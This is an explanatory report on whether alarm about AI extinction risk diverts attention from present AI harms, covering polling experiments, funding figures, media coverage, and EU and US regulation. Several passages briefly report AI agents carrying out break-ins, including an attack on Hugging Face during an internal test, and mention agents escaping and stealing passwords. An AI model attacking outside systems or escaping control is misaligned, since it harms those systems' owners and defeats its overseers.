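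The experiments were also short. Participants answered after reading five headlines, while the critics worry about years of coverage. By February 2024, the control group had already lived through the warnings of 2023. If those warnings had distracted people, the control group would have been distracted too, and comparing it with people who read five more headlines wouldn't show that effect.

Hoes and Gilardi also measured some outcomes closer to action, such as whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their journal article concentrates on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes summarises the result by saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. The evidence supports this claim, which is more modest than the journal article's title.

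Participants from two rich countries also cannot represent everyone. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticizes wealthy people in the global North for treating extinction as the most important danger while others already suffer from AI, citing misinformation in Kenya. A British participant could be fully alert to job losses in Britain without ever having thought about Kenya.

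### Trends after the spring of 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald tried to test the distraction claim by looking at how editors, funders and lawmakers had behaved. That spring, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the Statement on AI Risk had put extinction in the news. Grunewald reasoned that if the claim were true, present harms and the people who work on them should have lost ground.

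Grunewald found little sign that attention to extinction takes attention from present harms. Google searches for algorithmic bias and for critics such as Gebru, Buolamwini and Bender stayed level or rose. Several of these critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit fits the claim better, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. He thinks this makes sense for an international meeting, because governments can deal with many present harms at home.

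He also estimated how searches for extinction affected other searches, after allowing for general interest in AI. When searches for extinction rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized change), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and those for copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He admits this is weak evidence, because other events may have influenced both kinds of search, and people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

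The larger difficulty is that ChatGPT had just increased interest in everything about AI. Suppose searches for algorithmic bias rose by 20% but would have risen by 50% if nobody had mentioned extinction. The trend would look reassuring even though talk of extinction had prevented most of the increase. Grunewald, who works on AI governance and says he is closer to the people concerned about extinction, doesn't claim to have ruled this out.

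Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction claim "largely unsupported". They divide it into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, more power over policy for executives, a public debate about the future, and laws about the future. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

Some critics say that frightening talk about AI attracts investment. Investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the figure for 2022. The best reply is that the success of ChatGPT would explain both the investment and the fear. Companies also still respond to present harms that embarrass them. In February 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures.

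This is a good answer to people who assume that extinction talk is behind everything the industry does. But their evidence that present harms haven't lost attention comes largely from Grunewald, so it shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. They also accept that there may be trade-offs. A team that spends a month removing racist text from a model's training data can't spend the same month testing whether the model tries to escape.

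### Who gets the money

The figures on funding are poor, though funding ought to be easier to measure than attention. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over how many years. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI, gave that field roughly $50 million in 2023. The ten philanthropies' money would come to about twice as much a year as Open Philanthropy's if spent over two years, but less than half as much if spent over ten.

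Later announcements don't suggest that present harms have run out of donors. In October 2025 a coalition of foundations launched Humanity AI, which promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, jobs, education and culture. That is

$500 million ÷ 5 = $100 million a year.

Grunewald also found that the Ford and MacArthur foundations gave major grants in 2023 to critics' organisations, including Gebru's institute. He points out that foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of these decisions may have come before the alarm.

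All of these figures leave out a great deal. AI companies pay their own safety researchers and don't publish comparable accounts. Governments have also spent money, including the £100 million Britain initially put into its AI taskforce in 2023. Some work, such as research on explaining a model's decisions, belongs in both categories.

Even complete accounts wouldn't show what donors would have funded otherwise. Many people fund work on extinction because they think AI could end humanity. If they stopped believing this, they might fund work on malaria or animal welfare rather than Gebru's. To test the distraction claim, somebody would have to find donors who used to fund work on present harms and see whether they moved their money to work on extinction.

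### Jacob Coxon and the summer's break-ins

In a more recent case, on 8 September 2026, Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because the companies were "gambling with our lives". He repeated his warning on prime-time television. The next day Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god", as Ball recounts in Prospect.

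Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the reaction to the summer's break-ins by AI agents, which they say produced only a smattering of headlines. They say the coverage differed by orders of magnitude. That is an impression and not a count of articles, but it is plausible. It seems strange for a forecast that nobody can check to get far more coverage than an attack that actually happened.

They think the difference is easy to explain. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas everyone can understand the idea of being killed. They also think people who work on AI safety, frustrated by the silence over the summer, were ready to talk to any journalist who called. The public also learned that some executives put the chance of disaster quite high and were building the technology anyway.

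Fortune (2026) offers another explanation, which fits poorly with the distraction claim. When Hinton resigned in 2023, and when the OpenAI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in 2024, there was hardly any public opposition to AI. In February and March 2026, three sets of polls recorded the first majorities against data centres. By September, Coxon was talking to people who were already angry with the industry. If this is right, a present grievance helped the extinction warning spread. We can't be sure, because a single resignation could have attracted attention for many reasons, including the break-ins.

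Lennard, by contrast, finds the timing suspicious, because executives began talking about the apocalypse just as people of all parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. The executives may have been trying to change the subject, but this would be a risky way to calm people already hostile to their industry, and she doesn't show that opposition to data centres weakened afterwards.

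The comparison between Coxon and the break-ins is also less useful to critics like Gebru than it first seems. The break-ins worried many of the people who worry about extinction, so the two stories didn't belong to opposite camps. They may not have competed for attention at all. TPR's guide to the debate, for example, begins with Coxon and then explains the attack on Hugging Face, which may have been news to some readers. If Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, there is little reason to think that television producers would have used the time to cover wrongful arrests or benefits decisions.

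Bender's criticism of the coverage is harder to answer. She lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Like Ball, she objects that journalists defer to people from the industry, while critics end up in a "sceptics box". Television time is limited, and ten minutes spent interviewing Hinton can't be spent asking a specialist in labour or civil rights what AI is doing now. Journalists could remedy this by inviting other guests and asking harder questions, without anyone having to stop discussing extinction.

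### Concern and salience

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about AI, from salience, which is how important they think AI is compared with everything else. They cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

Most people, it appears, can believe that AI may kill everyone and still care more about other issues. Polling figures from the analyst David Shor, which thezvi relays, show that soon after Coxon's resignation, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. When voters ranked issues by importance, AI came 22nd out of 39.

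This also shows a gap in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which measured concern but not salience. Editors and politicians respond to both, and salience is scarce because one issue can move up a ranking only if another moves down.

According to Shor, the salience of AI rose as much in one week as it had in the previous year. If that is right, AI must have overtaken some other issues, but those issues may have been unrelated to AI. Because AI is a single item in the ranking, we can't tell from it whether voters became more interested in discrimination and surveillance too, or only in extinction.

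### Did the alarm help regulation in general?

The opposing view is that alarm about extinction makes people more willing to regulate AI of every kind. *The Other AIs*, published in The Contrarian, holds both this view and the distraction claim. It welcomes the panic for getting lawmakers to talk about regulation, but argues that the more we discuss what AI might decide to do, the less we discuss what its makers are choosing to do now.

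*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the range doesn't show a trend.

It is much less clear that the alarm created this support. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that eight in ten Americans favour regulation even if it slows innovation. But in a 2025 Gallup poll, well before Coxon resigned, 80% already wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The two figures may come from the same poll. Coxon probably didn't persuade many people to support regulation, because most already did, but he may have made them and their representatives treat it as more urgent.

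Politicians' schedules are consistent with this. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington that month, and about six others came in to ask questions. Some just wanted to know how much time was left. These members were paying more attention to AI than before, but they were spending the afternoon with someone who thinks AI will kill everyone. If they had met Gebru instead, they might have heard a very different account of the problem.

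Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to keep people interested. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. CFG's summary of the work, *From catastrophic to concrete*, adds that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. Coxon's success a year later doesn't necessarily contradict this. His message spread because it was news, whereas people in a test have to read what they are given, and a week of excitement doesn't show that a campaign can be sustained.

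If the test is right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to campaign on present harms as well. Some people who focus on present harms also partly agree with them. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation* that her organisation has focused on people's experiences with AI today rather than on self-improving AI. But she thinks both problems come partly from companies making decisions too quickly, and she wants companies to have more time for safety testing.

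To test whether alarm about extinction helps or hurts attention to present harms, researchers could ask the same people, before and after an event that raises such alarm, how they rank problems such as biased hiring, surveillance, job losses and extinction. They could also count the articles about each problem and check how often reporters who covered extinction had previously covered something else.

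The two causes may soon have to compete directly in Congress. Brad Carson, who co-founded an Anthropic-backed group that campaigns for regulation, said in the Hindustan Times article that supporters may have to compromise to win votes from both parties. One choice is whether a bill should cover only existential risks, such as help with biological weapons, or also liability and children's use of chatbots. Dropping the protections for children to save the rest of a bill would set back efforts against present harms only if those protections could otherwise have passed.

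## What each view asks governments to do

People who think harm depends on context usually want use-based rules, which apply when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as choosing whom to hire, however simple the program is. People who fear catastrophe usually want capability-based rules, which apply to any model that is powerful enough, whatever it is used for.

A use-based rule leaves harmless uses alone, but it can come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when no customer was using them for anything. A capability-based rule can apply during development, but lawmakers then need a way to measure capability. They usually count the calculations it took to train the model, which engineers estimate with a rule of thumb:

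calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same text would take just over 10²⁵, the European Union's threshold, though the larger model would hardly be more dangerous.

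### The two tracks of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains both kinds of rule. Its use-based rules cover a list of high-risk uses, including hiring, credit, education, policing and the courts. A system counts as high-risk because of its intended purpose, which is the use its provider (usually its developer) describes in its instructions and advertising. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems.

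Narayanan and Kapoor, who generally favour looking at context, think such lists are too crude. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that one program in a benefits office may decide claims while another only turns scanned forms into text. The Act partly allows for this. Under a clause reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. But providers initially make this judgement themselves, and they have an incentive to describe their programs as minor.

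The capability-based track covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean, roughly, large-scale risk from the most capable models, not only harm that spreads through connected institutions. Companies that provide these models must assess and reduce such risks, and most do so by following a voluntary code of practice. According to Georgetown University's CSET, companies following the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and reassess it until it is acceptable.

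### Voter manipulation under both tracks

Voter manipulation falls partly under each track. The list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence an election or the way people vote. The aim is to protect the right to vote from undue outside interference, according to the European Commission's *Recital 62*. A party that built a chatbot to win over voters would therefore have a high-risk system, even if the chatbot used somebody else's general-purpose model.

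The list leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software for organising a campaign. This exemption seems reasonable for a program that schedules volunteers, but it may also cover one that identifies which voters are easiest to sway, as long as a human canvasser speaks to them. A separate EU law restricts the use of personal data to target political advertisements online.

The word "intended" creates a bigger gap. If a popular chatbot gives slanted answers about candidates because of its training data, its provider can truthfully say it never meant to influence the election. In *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy doubts that the Act protects elections well enough, because it is so hard to fit any application into the high-risk category.

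Under the capability-based track, a company with one of the most advanced models has to consider harmful manipulation whether or not it intends to be involved in politics. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code also mentions harm to democratic processes, and companies have to write scenarios of how each risk could arise. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories were still discussing how to identify such scenarios for manipulation.

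But this track doesn't cover small models. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a campaign could make one persuasive with far fewer than 10²⁵ calculations.

| Case | Use-based track | Capability-based track |
|---|---|---|
| A party's chatbot urges people to vote for it | High-risk | Covers only the company behind the underlying model, if the model is advanced enough |
| A popular chatbot slants its answers about candidates | Probably not high-risk if nobody intended it | The company has to consider manipulation |
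| Software chooses which voters canvassers should visit | Probably exempt, since voters don't see the output | Not covered, unless it uses an advanced model |
| A foreign group runs a small model through fake accounts | High-risk, but the group will ignore the law | Not covered |

The Act has other rules that apply to elections. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that this won't make the AI less persuasive. The Act also bans manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. It would be hard to show that a chatbot caused a voter such harm by persuading him to support a different candidate, especially if most of what it said was true.

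A newer part of the Act suggests a way to deal with the problem of intention. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without much modification, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for elections, but harmful political persuasion is harder to recognise than a sexual image. Any good chatbot can foreseeably produce a persuasive political argument, and voters often want one.

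### Regulation by sector, accountability and resilience

Mueller, who thinks fear of AGI rests on three fallacies, wants existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. According to Georgia Tech's account of his article, the Food and Drug Administration would handle medical AI, for example, and copyright law would apply to companies that copy material from the web. The Internet Governance Project, which Mueller directs, warns that fear of AGI could lead to overregulation and central control of the digital economy.

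Regulators who already know hospitals will probably notice a bad sepsis program sooner than a new AI agency would. But the same model may be used in hospitals, banks and schools, and each sector's regulator would have to find the model's faults separately. It is also unclear which sector the attack on Hugging Face belonged to. Mueller says that programmers can correct a machine that does something wrong, but they have to find out in time.

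AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, wants more accountability for the systems that companies and governments already use. Its methods, described in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), include assessing how a system affects people's rights and investigating what happens to those people. For example, AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots during regional elections in Germany and found that safeguards against election misinformation often failed to recognise regional candidates.

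Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously and argue that their work helps with these too. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and eroded democracies might be unable to cooperate against an existential threat. Loi and colleagues admit that showing how much this matters would take more research.

The AI Act will soon require some of what AlgorithmWatch wants. From 2 December 2027, certain organisations must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it, and send the results to the authorities. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments. But the duty mainly covers public bodies, providers of public services, and some banks and insurers, so most private employers won't have to carry one out. Officials may also fill in the form only after they have decided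 to buy the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences or bans on open models. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare this with nuclear weapons control, which depends on enriched uranium being hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they say freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They also point out that the American government restricted encryption in the 1990s to stop criminals using it. It later gave up, and encryption made online banking possible.

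Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if restrictions delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, governments should prepare for everyone to have it. Governments would pay people to find software flaws, help schools and hospitals test their defences, and screen orders for DNA. These measures would cost AI companies little but other people a good deal. If securing each of America's roughly 6,000 hospitals cost $500,000, the total would be $3 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience needs many agencies to work well together, and that the American government isn't known for this. Even a few months' delay could also be very valuable if it let hospitals repair a flaw before criminals found it.

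### Pacing and pausing

People who expect catastrophe don't think preparation will be enough. Some want companies to train or release the most advanced models only as fast as others can test them. Others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to be able to stop the development of such models. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, but in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

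A ban in one country would delay new medicines and might just move the work to another country, so governments would need a treaty and some way to inspect one another's data centres.

Inspection would get harder over time. Suppose governments banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and better methods let developers get the same result with a third of the calculations each year. After three years, a model that used to need 10²⁶ calculations would need only

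10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴.

The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. This is a serious drawback, but the people with the most money and chips are still likely to reach superintelligence first, and there are few enough of them to watch.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a middle course in which governments avoid heavy regulation now but build the ability to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. This should appeal to people who are unsure about the risk. But it depends on officials recognising when to act, and people who fear a sudden takeover think officials may not get the chance.

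### Measures both sides can support

Incident reporting is probably the easiest measure to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor include it among the policies that help however AI develops, and forecasters need such reports to estimate how often AI agents escape. The AI Act already requires companies with the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that what gets reported depends on what counts as serious. The Act's definition includes deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that escapes and steals a few passwords may have caused none of these, even though regulators need to know about the escape most of all.

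Outside audits also have wide support. The 2023 pause letter called for them, and Narayanan and Kapoor list them as common ground, along with transparency and legal protection for safety researchers. According to Uuk, an open letter in November 2026 called on the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their models, because the strictest duties now depend on what companies say about themselves.

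People who agree on audits may still disagree about what auditors should look for. Testing whether a model helps people make a virus reveals nothing about whether a hospital's software underestimates how ill black patients are. If a law requires only the virus test, people who work on bias gain very little from the agreement.

Liability could apply to both kinds of harm. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* describes a draft bill in the US Congress, the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue developers when an AI does something harmful that would be illegal if a person did it. But liability works worst for the largest and smallest harms. If a company with $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful, and nobody could sue after human extinction. A job applicant whom ten employers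 reject may never suspect that one program was responsible, and so may never sue.

### The conflict over open models

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to cautiously encourage open-weight models, because these models increase competition, help defenders and let independent researchers study AI. Without them, more hospitals and banks would depend on the same few companies and share the same weaknesses. But developers can't take open models back after releasing them, and Guerra's team at RAND found that their safeguards are easy to remove.

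Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that compromise can't resolve the policy disagreement. In their view, open models make society safer if AI is a normal technology, but could otherwise release a superintelligence that nobody can control. Restricting open models would concentrate power in a few companies, which is the outcome many critics of the focus on extinction fear most.

The two sides conflict less over any particular model. Testers could check each one before release and object only if it would help an attacker much more than existing models do. Most models would probably pass. The two sides would still disagree about borderline models, because a mistaken release could not be undone.

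### Did Europe delay one kind of law to make room for the other?

If concern about extinction diverts lawmakers from present harms, we would expect laws based on what AI models can do to advance while laws based on how AI is used stall. Europe in the summer of 2026 seems to fit this pattern. On 27 July, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk uses. Six days later, the European Commission gained new powers over general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

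According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for listed uses, such as hiring and elections, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028. The new date for listed uses falls after France's presidential election.

The delay and the start of the Commission's powers are less connected than their dates suggest. Two years earlier, the original Act had already set the date when those powers would begin, so they didn't require a delay. Officially, the delay happened because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the authorities they needed. The code of practice for general-purpose models, by contrast, was finished in July 2025.

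The official reasons for the delay may be incomplete. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, cited complexity and competitiveness when they asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The American government was also pressing for less regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper on this kind of argument, quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the delay, but these people were arguing about cost and competition, not extinction, and most of them would have been glad to see both kinds of rule weakened.

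The Omnibus also added the ban on sexual images, which protects people from a present harm. Companies that break it face fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum percentage for general-purpose models.

The Commission doesn't seem to have put enormous resources into overseeing the most advanced models either. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began. National authorities do most of the work on high-risk uses, so assigning 36 people to this unit can't explain why some countries were late in setting up their authorities. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards. The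 open letter that Uuk describes urges the Commission to go further if necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market.

### The record in American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a capability-based law. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. That definition wouldn't cover a benefits program that ruined thousands of families.

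New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles it but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 also targets developers of the most advanced models.

Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, by contrast, was use-based. It required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. After businesses complained about the cost, lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law before it took effect. California's law on AI-only firing is also use-based. How much it helps workers will depend on what counts as a human decision, since a manager who approves every recommendation in a few seconds adds little protection. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the EU's draft guidance tries to prevent this by considering how much the AI influences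 a decision, even if a person formally makes it.

California has adopted both kinds of law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill on automated firing, saying its restrictions were too broad, but the state has since adopted the law on AI-only firing. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on advanced models, partly because its rules did not depend on whether people used a model in risky settings. The argument from context therefore helped to defeat a bill about catastrophic risk.

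Other states don't fit the displacement claim well either. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. New York has banned rent-setting software and also passed the RAISE Act. Colorado weakened its discrimination law without adopting a law on advanced models in its place.

The federal government's opposition to Colorado's law also had little to do with extinction. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, President Trump objected that the law might force AI models to produce false results. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that both the order and a Justice Department task force on AI litigation remain in place. The administration also opposes binding safety rules for advanced models.

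This is reasonable evidence that one kind of law doesn't generally replace the other, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. States inclined to regulate technology will tend to pass both kinds, and they might have passed even more laws on discrimination if nobody had raised the risk of extinction. Finding out would require looking at failed bills and asking the legislators who dropped them what they worked on instead.

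### Congress after the midterms

A national AI law could override state laws, which is called preemption. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan proposal to do this, made in June. If Congress passed safety rules for advanced models in exchange for overriding state laws on every use of AI, people who face discrimination could lose protection because of a law meant to prevent catastrophe. That loss would result from the terms of the deal rather than from concern about extinction itself.

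The midterm elections made such a deal less likely. From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers, and most of their proposals would let states keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

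The other proposals cover both kinds of harm. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists emergency "kill switches" and bans on superintelligence alongside bills on data centres, workers and civil rights. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee responsible for much technology policy, wants independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but for now they are relying on the companies to cooperate.

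Few of these bills are likely to become law soon. Most need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and, with the 259 House seats they had won by the start of December, about 31 in the House. According to the National Law Review, limits on chip exports and online protections for children have the best chance. The chip limits might slow the development of advanced AI in China, and the protections for children address harms that parents already complain about, so Congress could pass both without deciding which kind of risk matters more.
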